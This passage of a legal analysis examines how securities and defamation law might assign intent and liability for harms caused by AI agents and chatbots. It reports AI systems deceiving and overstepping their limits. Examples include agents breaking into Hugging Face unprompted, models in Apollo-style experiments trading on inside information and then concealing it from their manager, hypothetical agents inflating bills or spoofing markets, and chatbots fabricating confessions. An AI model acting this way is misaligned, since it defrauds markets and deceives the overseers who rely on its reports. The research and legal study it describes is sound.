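Several lawyers doubt that such evidence will exist for more autonomous systems. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarizes an article by Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, subtitled "The vanishing defendant". Hall argues that securities liability depends on attributing conduct to humans and assessing their intent and control. When an AI agent pursues an objective for long periods without direction, it is hard to establish "who decided what, and why". In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no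 human had told them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in those markets, and whether anything could replace scienter if no person was behind the crime.

The same difficulty arises in futures trading law. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, has consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading. But it is unclear how the earlier cases apply to a system that places and cancels orders by its own logic.

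Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, test criminal law with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a struggling hospital tells its AI agent to bill the government and maximize receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive and begins to inflate the bills. In the second, a trading firm forbids its agent to violate securities law, but the agent has learned from a copy of the U.S. Code that predates the 2010 ban on spoofing. It concludes that spoofing is legal and does it extensively.

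Peterson and Nolette argue that no human in either case acted "knowingly" or "willfully", and that the people involved were negligent at worst. Courts are reluctant to imprison a person for someone else's act without some personal blame. Prosecuting the company is also difficult, because its criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", as a federal appeals court put it in a 2009 tobacco case.

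The hospital is the better example. In the spoofing case, intent is hard to prove because the firm's employees did not know about the orders. The age of the agent's legal materials matters little, since spoofing requires an intent to cancel an order, and a human trader with an outdated law book would still have had that intent.

Peterson and Nolette also quote Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer who wrote in 2020 that an AI system's decision process may be so opaque that it has no "ascertainable intent that can be examined or queried". On this view, treating the AI agent as if it were an employee would not solve the problem, because a court still could not find out what that employee had been thinking. In civil cases, at least, courts can usually identify a company whose system it was and treat it as the defendant, but the guilty mind is still missing.

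### The insider-trading experiments

Bathaee's argument needs some qualification now that many models write out their reasoning before they act. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, read that reasoning in a simulated case of securities fraud. Manabat, in *Artificial Insider*, describes the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio for a fictional firm and could research shares, make trades and send messages. The researchers then put it under pressure in three ways:

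- its manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results;
- its search for promising low-risk and medium-risk trades failed;
- another employee predicted a general fall in the market.

An employee then told the model about an unannounced merger and warned it that trading on the information was not allowed.

In the main version of the experiment, GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. When it reported to its manager, it hid the real reason about 90% of the time, and it usually kept hiding it when the manager asked directly. In its private reasoning, it generally recognized that the trade was unethical and illegal, weighed the risks and found a justification. Nobody had told it to trade on the tip or to lie.

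Manabat points out that the researchers designed the experiment to provoke misconduct, and knows of no real case in which a misaligned AI system committed insider trading. GPT-4 is also an old model. But *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with seven openly available models and compared a single agent with a team of three. In the basic team, one agent collected information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to the manager. The researchers varied the instructions and the kind of pressure, and ran 100 trials of each combination. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it.

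| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed the reason in its report, among runs with the trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept concealing it when asked directly, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were much more likely than lone agents to make the illegal trade, but agents that traded were about equally likely to hide the reason in either setting. When the company's survival was threatened, 95.6% of team runs included the trade. Another model classified the results, so some classifications may be wrong, and the models tested were smaller than today's leading ones. The rates therefore don't reliably predict what a bank's system would do, but the behavior is clearly not unique to GPT-4.

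*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives careful reasons to doubt that this counts as intent. It describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program will trade and deny it, though nothing in it is trying to deceive anyone. To find out whether language models do anything more than this, Shkolnikov repeated parts of the experiment on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favored an honest or a dishonest answer before it gave one.

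Some of the results look a lot like intent. The models favored concealment more when the manager did not already know where the tip had come from, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Random answers would not vary with what the manager knew. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, shrinking to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when the questions were worded negatively.

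Telling the model to maximize returns made concealment more likely, even when concealment would have lost money. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the model was not simply pursuing its stated goal. When the prompt already gave a goal and a reason to hide the source, adding an explicit instruction to hide it raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments cannot show that the deceptive objective was the model's own, because it may have come from the prompt or the training data.

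This last argument has limited legal importance, because courts do not ask where a human's motive came from. A salesman who lies because his bonus depends on it still intends to lie. Tracing the origin of the objective is useful mainly because it may identify a responsible person. In these experiments, the manager demanded better results but did not ask for a crime, and was then deceived by the report. The employee who passed on the tip had said not to use it. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a system can conceal information in response to what its audience knows, but no human in them had scienter.

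Shkolnikov also gives lawyers reason to be cautious about an AI system's explanation of a past trade, which may be made up only when they ask for it. When the two models were told to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE", their later reports of the choice were spread across all ten. Every run had been identical until the models were asked what they had chosen, so no particular choice could have existed before then. Reasoning that a system wrote before the trade is better evidence, though it still does not prove what caused the trade.

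### Four ways to fill the gap

#### Treating the model's goal as intent

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even a simple trial-and-error agent can have intent. They use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not require planning, and an agent rewarded for a result plausibly wants it in the relevant sense. Ashton and Franklin add that some offenses, especially those involving deception, depend on intent, so refusing to find intent in algorithms makes the laws against them unenforceable.

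This approach works best for trading agents with a clear reward, but proving belief remains a problem. Byrd's agent learned to slant its social media posts without any information about what a post was, so it is hard to say that it believed they would mislead anyone. Another difficulty is Shkolnikov's finding that models do not consistently follow their stated goal. The approach also does not cover ordinary hallucinations. The fund company's chatbot gained nothing by saying that the fund was insured, so there is no goal to treat as intent, even though the customers lost as much as they would have in a deliberate fraud.

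#### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that because AI agents lack intentions, a rule that requires intent might free people who use AI agents from liability. They would therefore judge AI systems, and the companies that use them, by objective standards such as negligence or strict liability.

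Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely more on civil statutes. They suggest that legislatures could lower the state of mind required for some crimes to negligence, or remove the requirement. American food and drug law already makes corporate officers strictly liable for some misdemeanors.

A negligence standard is the simplest remedy, and it covers both hallucinations and strategic deception. But Congress would have to act to allow it under Section 10(b), because *Hochfelder* rules out negligence. The more serious objection is that nobody knows what reasonable care requires of a system that is expected to make some mistakes. A chatbot that is right 96% of the time may be better than the call center it replaced. Strict liability avoids this question but holds a careful company as liable as a careless one, which could lead companies to withdraw useful tools or have them refuse to answer.

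Research may gradually make the standard of care clearer. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of team runs with sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%. A second stage of training reduced it to 15%, with little loss of ability on standard tests. If such methods prove reliable outside a simulation, a company that ignores them will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

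#### A sliding scale

Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, would vary the liability standard with the system's purpose, design and autonomy, the predictability of harm, and the amount of human supervision and transparency. A company that let an autonomous system prepare its initial public offering documents without meaningful safeguards would be strictly liable for errors. A company whose staff closely supervised an AI tool that helped draft routine reports from verified data would be liable only if it acted with scienter. In 2018, Bathaee had proposed a scale based on autonomy and transparency.

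A sliding scale is appealing because it holds companies responsible for giving up control, but it is easiest to apply at the two ends, where existing law is already similar. Section 11 already makes a company liable for false statements in its offering documents almost regardless of fault, though underwriters and experts can defend themselves by proving they investigated properly. Most disputes would fall in the middle. A customer-service chatbot, for example, is highly autonomous, but its task is narrow, its mistakes are predictable in general but not in detail, and staff may read a sample of its answers. Choudhuri does not say what standard would apply to it, and a company could not easily work that out before being sued.

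#### Presuming scienter

A court could instead presume that a deployer had scienter unless the deployer proves it took reasonable steps to prevent the deception. The proposed FAIRR Act contains a version of this rule. The presumption would put the burden of proof on the party that holds the test results and complaint logs, which would solve much of the problem *Tellabs* creates for customers. It would also reward companies for testing.

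Choudhuri objects that AI systems regularly exceed their programmed limits, and that blanket liability for unforeseeable conduct would discourage innovation. A reasonable-steps defense weakens this objection, because a company that took sensible precautions against foreseeable errors would not be liable for unforeseeable ones.

A better objection is that the presumption treats carelessness as dishonesty. A company that fails to take reasonable steps has been negligent, but a finding of fraud can bring heavier penalties, void its insurance and ruin reputations. In a criminal trial, a presumption that required the defendant to disprove intent would also violate the Constitution.

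Section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 avoids this problem by shifting the burden of proof. A person who sells securities by means of a false prospectus or oral communication is liable to the buyer unless the seller proves that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Liability does not require a finding that the seller committed fraud. The fund company's customers might be able to use this section, since mutual funds continuously offer new shares to the public. They would have to persuade a court that a chat message counts as a prospectus or an oral communication, and the Supreme Court read "prospectus" narrowly in 1995.

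### Is one complaint enough?

How much the complaint matters to the fund company's liability depends on the standard.

| Standard | First 200 purchases ($400,000) | Later 300 purchases ($600,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 as it stands | Probably no liability, unless someone responsible knew of the developer's warning and ignored an obvious danger | Liability if the company was reckless after the complaint |
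| Model's goal as intent | No liability; the wrong answer served no goal | No liability on this basis |
| Negligence | Liability if a careful company would have tested for errors of the kind the developer described | Liability, and easier to prove |
| Sliding scale | Uncertain | Uncertain, though the company's failure to supervise counts against it |
| Presumed scienter | Liability unless the company proves reasonable steps | Almost certain liability |

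The SEC could bring a negligence case over all 500 purchases under Section 17(a), but that might not repay the customers. The agency can generally make a wrongdoer give up its own net profits, and the fund company's profit on these sales was probably a small fee. A negligence claim under state law, like the one that succeeded against Air Canada, may be worth more to the first 200 buyers.

Recovery for the later purchases depends largely on whether one complaint was enough notice. In *Aaron*, two salesmen at a brokerage told investors that a lawn-care company was about to make a small car. The company's lawyer twice telephoned their supervisor, Aaron, and described what they were saying. Aaron's own files showed no such plans. He promised that the false statements would stop, but all he did was tell one of the salesmen about the complaint and ask him to contact the lawyer. The trial judge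 found that Aaron had scienter because he had intentionally failed to stop statements he knew to be false. The appeals court did not decide whether that finding was right, and the Supreme Court sent the case back, so the finding is useful as an illustration but is not a precedent.

A court could reasonably treat the single customer complaint the fund company received as weaker notice than two calls from a lawyer. Customers misremember conversations, and even a correct complaint may describe a single mistake. A company that receives hundreds of complaints a week cannot shut down its website over each one.

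On the other hand, the fund company needed to do very little investigation. Aaron had to compare the salesmen's claims with the reports in his files, while anyone at the company would have known immediately that the chatbot's answer was false. The company also had the transcript and could have asked the chatbot the same question a hundred times in a few minutes. At an error rate of 4%, it would have received about four wrong answers on average, with a less than 2% chance of receiving none. The developer's warning gave it reason to think the mistake was not isolated.

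One specific complaint should therefore be enough to show recklessness if a responsible employee read it. If the company's software logged the complaint but nobody read it, the case is weaker, and customers would have to argue that running a financial chatbot without reading complaints about it was itself an extreme departure from ordinary care. That argument seems fairly strong against a company that sells investments to the public, but existing cases support it much less.

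A court would probably also allow the company some time to act. If 50 of the later purchases were made during a reasonable investigation, the losses that customers could recover by proving recklessness would fall from $600,000 to $500,000. The company could hardly justify a much longer delay, because it could have blocked questions about deposit insurance and shown a fixed, correct answer instead, without repairing the model or taking the chatbot offline.

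## What defamation cases show about proving an AI company's fault

Most American court rulings on falsehoods that a model made up by itself have come in defamation suits. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Supreme Court set this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect public debate. According to Techdirt, the Court declined in mid-2026 to hear a case in which the lawyer Alan Dershowitz hoped to overturn the rule.

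Actual malice is close to scienter, since knowledge or recklessness is enough for either. But recklessness is harder to prove in defamation, where a public figure has to show that the defendant actually suspected the statement was false. In securities law, an obvious danger can be enough. The public figure also needs clear and convincing evidence, while an investor only has to show scienter is more likely than not. A company that acted with actual malice would therefore almost always have scienter too, but a company that did not might still be reckless under securities law.

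### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On May 3, 2023, his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of what followed, based on the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

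Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then opened a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl entered the link again with no other text, ChatGPT apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and described a suit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes, named Walters as the defendant, and produced what it presented as a paragraph about him from the complaint. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the case number ChatGPT supplied belonged to an unrelated case.

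Riehl had the real complaint, confirmed within 90 minutes that the story was false, and published nothing. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued a month later without first telling OpenAI about the error.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law firm Haynes Boone calls it the first known thoroughly reasoned American decision on defamation by AI. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link, a notice under the text box warned of inaccurate information, and he knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. She also found that he had not believed the claim. That finding is slightly oversimplified, because OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its own brief that Riehl at one point suspected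 ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files.

Walters also failed to prove fault. His lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, since that standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. On actual malice, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut him.

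The last ground was damages. Walters had conceded that he suffered no harm, and he could not get punitive damages under Georgia law because he had never asked for a retraction.

These grounds would carry different weight in a securities case. Riehl's disbelief would defeat a private suit, since an investor who does not believe a statement has not relied on it, but few investors have the true document in front of them. The negligence ruling is irrelevant to Rule 10b-5, but it matters for SEC cases under Section 17(a) and for claims like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada, which the airline lost after offering little evidence that it had taken care. Walters lost after offering no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, so the fund company's customers would be wise to hire an expert who can explain how other financial firms test their chatbots. They could still have trouble, because a company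 as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it, as law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

The ruling on actual malice is the most relevant to scienter. OpenAI's steps to reduce hallucination showed that it was not indifferent to errors in general, which was enough because nobody had told it about the error in this case. Such steps can't rule out actual malice in every case, though Goldman takes the court to imply that they do. A newspaper with an excellent fact-checking department still acts with actual malice if its editor prints a story he knows is false.

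### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, says he repeatedly told Google about its AI's errors about him. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, about two months after settling a similar suit against Meta. His suit concerns 22 outputs produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. These included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, that he had joined the January 6 riot at the U.S. Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says Google's AI invented all of the claims and the sources it cited for them, and Google does not contend that any of the claims are true.

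He first complained in December 2023, in a post on X that tagged Google's chief executive. The post was about Bard, the chatbot that Google merged into Gemini two months later. A Google employee contacted him the day he posted, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He posted again that month. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

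A Google spokesperson said most of the allegations related to Bard's hallucinations, which the company addressed in 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as being about Bard. But all 22 outputs date from after the merger and both letters.

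On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the suit, because Delaware lets a case proceed at this stage if the plaintiff could possibly win. To win, Starbuck will have to prove that particular people at Google who were responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. Neither side had shown Adams his letters to Google, so she assumed they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who might then have done nothing. Google objected that he had written to its lawyers and not its engineers, but Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no part in policing what the AI published.

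*Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, discusses Delaware's "unusually permissive" pleading rules, which limit what securities lawyers can learn from the decision. An ordinary federal complaint must be plausible, not merely possible, and a securities complaint must also meet the stricter *Tellabs* test. A judge applying that test would want to know what the letters said, though Starbuck could presumably supply copies.

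### A chatbot's account of its maker's motives

Starbuck's most unusual evidence came from Google's AI, which he alleges admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to harm people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of routinely misrepresenting the truth. Adams accepted both allegations for now. Before seeing any evidence, she would not rule out that the AI could understand its own programming and had reported it accurately.

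In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) uses the judge's word, "sensational", to describe this theory for proving actual malice. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about AI and libel, is more dismissive. In Reason's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), he calls the supposed admissions red herrings that are not even evidence of the facts. He thinks the claim that Google's executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods and let them continue is much stronger. He adds that the malice that counts is the company's, not the AI's.

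Volokh seems right about motive. An employee's confession is persuasive because the employee may have witnessed the company's decisions, and because people seldom admit to wrongs they did not commit. A chatbot did not witness those decisions and has nothing to lose by confessing. Its training data probably includes many articles accusing Google of political bias, so a user who keeps asking about bias may get an answer that merely fits the conversation. The figure of 2,843,917 users looks like it came from a company log, but a chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations. Google can check the number, and Starbuck's lawyers can ask it to.

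The *Walters* transcript shows how unreliable such statements can be. ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open a link, then said it had read the document at that link. When Riehl later challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters. In Shkolnikov's experiment, two models also reported secret choices that they could not have made.

A lawyer could argue that a chatbot's confession is the company's own statement, since the Air Canada tribunal held that a chatbot's answers are. Evidence law generally allows a plaintiff to use a party's own statements against it, even when the speaker had no first-hand knowledge, so a judge might admit the transcript. But attribution only makes the company responsible for the words. A jury looking for clear and convincing proof would still have to ask how the chatbot could have known what Google's executives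 wanted. In a securities case, the argument would probably fail before reaching a jury, because the innocent explanation, that the chatbot made up the confession, is much more compelling than the guilty one.

Self-reports are still useful when someone can check them. The ABA Journal quotes a Gemini response describing "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck". Anyone can test that claim by asking Gemini about him a few hundred times. If Starbuck sent Google a copy of the response, it could also serve as notice to the company, whether or not Gemini had any insight into its own behavior.

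A chatbot may also reveal its hidden instructions. In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to display an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The output became good evidence when an xAI executive confirmed that an employee had added the instruction. Starbuck's lawyers can likewise ask for Gemini's instructions, its test results and any internal messages about him.

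### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor with about 200 employees, may have a stronger case than either man. Its salespeople noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Haynes Boone quotes Google's AI Overview as stating that Wolf River was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The attorney general had never sued the company, and Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited reported such a suit.

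Reason's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that in March 2025 a customer canceled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River because of what Google had shown, even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that it was false. The article also reports that Wolf River served its suit that month with a letter putting its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and by June estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Those figures will need a lot of support. Even $24.7 million equals about 165 canceled contracts at $150,000 each, and the profit lost on a contract is less than its price.

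Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it, which was 30 days after Google received the letter. No ruling on Google's fault appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Volokh considers the case much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states have been free to let private plaintiffs recover their actual losses by proving negligence. If the falsehood concerned a public issue, though, a private plaintiff generally must still prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages presumed without proof. A state's lawsuit against a business is probably a public issue, so Wolf River's case depends heavily on the customers it can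 show it lost.

It will also need evidence of what reasonable care required, which Walters lacked. One promising argument is that Google could have checked the overview against the pages it cited, as the Munich court thought it could. That would at least give a jury a specific precaution to consider, whereas Walters had argued in effect that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT at all.

### What makes a complaint count

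Another suit against Google, by James Keene, shows the value and limits of complaining to the company. Keene once helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, which inspired the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. He complained three times, and Google allegedly apologized each time and called the statements errors by its AI.

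In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let Keene sue over three of the four overviews. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes his reasons for distinguishing *Walters*. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen many signs that its answer was false. A person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants facts, "not AI work product", and has little reason to check an answer that cites a source. The parties dispute whether a disclaimer appeared, so Durkin left that question for later.

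Keene filed an amended complaint in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he must prove actual malice because he is a limited public figure, and he alleges that Google kept publishing falsehoods about him until late September 2026. Only some of the newer statements match what he had reported. An overview in June 2026 again said he was serving a life sentence. Others called him a gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin". Keene denies both, though he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, and the conviction was later expunged. His 2025 complaints are strong evidence that Google knew the life sentence was false, but much weaker evidence that it knew he had never sold guns.

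The results do not show that giving notice decides these cases. Starbuck and Keene gave notice and are winning so far, but Walters, who gave none, also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024. He lost only after both sides had gathered evidence, a stage Starbuck and Keene have yet to go through. As of October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for a chatbot's libel, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

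The better reason to value a specific complaint is that it can help prove actual malice. Once someone responsible at the company has received a complaint with proof that a particular sentence is false, the company knows the sentence is false, which it would not know merely from knowing that its model makes errors. An apology like the one Keene describes is especially useful because it shows that somebody at the company read the complaint and accepted it.

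The company must also have been able to do something about the falsehood. OpenAI's expert said that it is nearly impossible to foresee every error and not feasible to check every answer as the model writes it. That is a fair reply to Walters, but not to someone who has reported a particular falsehood. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would break off rather than write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. This shows that a developer can stop a known falsehood without solving hallucination, although a name filter is crude because it also blocks true statements, and politicians would probably abuse a right to demand one.

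In the fund example, the developer's warning falls between general knowledge and specific notice. The customer's complaint identified the exact falsehood, and the chatbot then repeated that falsehood to later customers. The company therefore could not argue that the complaint had been about something else, as Google can against part of Keene's suit.

### Where the comparison is weak

Actual malice and scienter use similar words, but they belong to suits that differ in almost every other way.

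| | Public figure suing for defamation | Investor suing under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was deceived | Other people | The investor, directly or through the price |
| Harm | Damage to reputation, and often distress | Financial loss |
| What recklessness requires | The defendant suspected that the statement was false | An extreme departure from ordinary care; an obvious danger can be enough |
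| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | More likely than not |
| Surviving a motion to dismiss | A possible claim in Delaware, a plausible one in federal court | A strong inference of scienter |

An investor therefore faces a harder test than Starbuck at the start of a case, but an easier one at trial. Starbuck could reach the evidence-gathering stage with letters whose contents the judge had not seen, which an investor almost certainly could not do. If both reached trial with the same proof that a company had ignored an obvious danger, however, the investor would be more likely to win.

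The free-speech reasons for requiring actual malice are weaker when the defendant is a company selling investments. The Supreme Court feared that newspapers would hold back true criticism of officials if every mistake could bring a lawsuit. An AI company might similarly argue that fear of liability could lead it to make its chatbot refuse questions about politicians. But public debate would probably lose little if a fund company's chatbot became more cautious about deposit insurance. American law already holds sellers liable for false prospectuses under standards much lower than actual malice.

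Defamation cases also lack a market price to measure the effect of a false statement. Wolf River has to find the customers who left and ask them why, and each answer is evidence about one contract. If a false AI Overview about a government lawsuit had been about a publicly traded company, the fall in its share price might have shown within hours how seriously investors took the claim.

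## Proving reliance and loss

When a falsehood moves a share price, investors can use the price to help prove both reliance and loss causation. The fund company's customers have no such price, but they have a written record of what the chatbot told them, which few victims of a spoken lie can produce.

### Three ways to prove reliance

The traditional way to prove reliance, as the Supreme Court described it in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), is to show that the investor knew of the statement and traded because of it. This suits someone who bought after talking to a salesman, but it works badly for trades on a stock exchange, because most buyers never read the company's announcements. Those who did would still have to prove what they would have done if they had known the truth.

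The shareholders in *Basic* had this problem. They sold while the company was denying merger talks, and a buyer later offered $46 a share. The Supreme Court allowed a presumption that they had relied on the denials by relying on the market price. Four of the six justices who took part supported this part of the decision. They reasoned that a person in a face-to-face deal weighs the information personally, whereas an investor on an exchange gets much of that assessment through the market price. To use the presumption, an investor must show that the falsehood was public and material, that the market was efficient, and that he or she traded after the falsehood and before the truth came out.

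A defendant can rebut the presumption. If professional traders already knew about the merger talks, the denials could not have affected the price. A shareholder who guessed the truth but sold anyway, perhaps because they worried about antitrust trouble, did not rely on the price.

In *Halliburton*, investors accused the oil services company of misrepresenting its likely asbestos liabilities, among other things. The company asked the Court to abolish *Basic*'s presumption, citing research that markets are often slow or irrational in absorbing news. Six justices kept it because, in their view, it needs only the modest premise that public news generally affects prices. Justice Thomas and two others would have overruled *Basic*. But the Court let companies defeat the presumption before a judge allows a class action, by showing that the falsehood had no "price impact". This can end a case early,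 because few investors with small losses will sue alone. When the case returned to Texas, a judge let the class proceed over only one of the alleged price falls, and Halliburton later settled for $100 million.

Price impact is harder to judge when a falsehood is alleged to have kept a price up rather than raised it. Goldman Sachs had assured investors that it had extensive procedures for managing conflicts of interest. Its shares fell in 2010 after the SEC accused it of misleading clients, and shareholders argued that the fall showed how much the assurances had supported the price. In 2021, the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic such statements are. Weil (2021) quotes its warning that the shareholders' inference "starts to break down" when the earlier statement is something like "we have faith in our business model" and the later bad news is specific. The Court also held, by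 six votes to three, that the defendant must prove the absence of price impact (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Supreme Court's Vacation of Class Certification Order in Decades-Long Class Action*). An appeals court ended the class action in 2023. If an AI company's shares fell after a particular accident and shareholders sued over a general promise to put safety first, the company could argue, as Goldman did, that the promise was too generic to have affected the price.

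Courts also presume reliance in some cases of silence, because it would be very hard to prove reliance on something nobody said. In *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), two employees of a Utah bank helped Ute shareholders sell stock in a company that managed their mineral rights. The employees did not tell them that the shares sold for more among outside buyers, in a market the two men had encouraged and earned commissions from. The Court held that investors need not prove reliance when a case mainly concerns a failure to disclose, if the defendant had a duty to speak and the hidden fact was material.

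This presumption probably does not help the fund company's customers, because the chatbot's "yes" was a misstatement rather than an omission. Their lawyer could describe the wrong as silence about the developer's warning. But almost any lie can be redescribed as a failure to tell the truth, and appeals courts have refused to apply *Affiliated Ute* on that basis. The presumption would fit an automated investment adviser that recommends a fund without mentioning that the adviser's owner earns a commission, since advisers have a duty to disclose such conflicts to clients.

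### Loss causation

An investor may trade because of a lie and then lose money for an unrelated reason. Dura Pharmaceuticals told investors that it expected regulators to approve an asthma spray device. In February 1998, Dura forecast lower earnings, mainly because of slow drug sales, and its shares lost almost half their value. In November, Dura disclosed that regulators would not approve the device. The shares dipped, then almost fully recovered within a week.

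The Supreme Court reasoned that overpaying was not itself a loss, because at that moment the buyer still owned a share worth the same inflated price. If the buyer later sells for less, the reason may be the lie, or it may be "changed economic circumstances, changed investor expectations" or news about the company or its industry, in Justice Breyer's words as The New York Times quotes them. Investors therefore usually try to tie the fall to a corrective disclosure, an announcement that reveals the truth. The large fall in Dura's share price came with a different announcement, and the corrective disclosure did little lasting damage to the price.

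### The fake Pentagon explosion

On the morning of May 22, 2023, a picture appeared on Facebook of smoke beside a building that a user said was near the Pentagon. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) reports that experts thought AI had probably generated it. The earliest tweet that the news agency AFP could find came from an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, but AFP could not trace the picture to its source, according to The New Arab's *Fake image Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*.

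More credible-looking accounts then repeated the claim. Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* names two: RT, the Russian state outlet, with more than three million followers, and an account with a blue check mark that falsely suggested a connection with Bloomberg News.

Just after 10 a.m. in New York, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by roughly 0.3% to its low for the session, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023). Snopes cites a fall of 0.26% four minutes after one prominent tweet. The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) gives a fall of 0.15%, and about 80 points on the Dow Jones index, and says the S&P 500 was positive again by 10:11. The figures may differ because they use different starting points,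 but in all the reports the fall was small and brief.

The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher in *Fake photo used in claim*. If both times are right, the market recovered more than 15 minutes before the denial. Traders may have noticed that the pictured building was not the Pentagon, or that no reporter in Washington had heard anything.

#### The $500 billion figure

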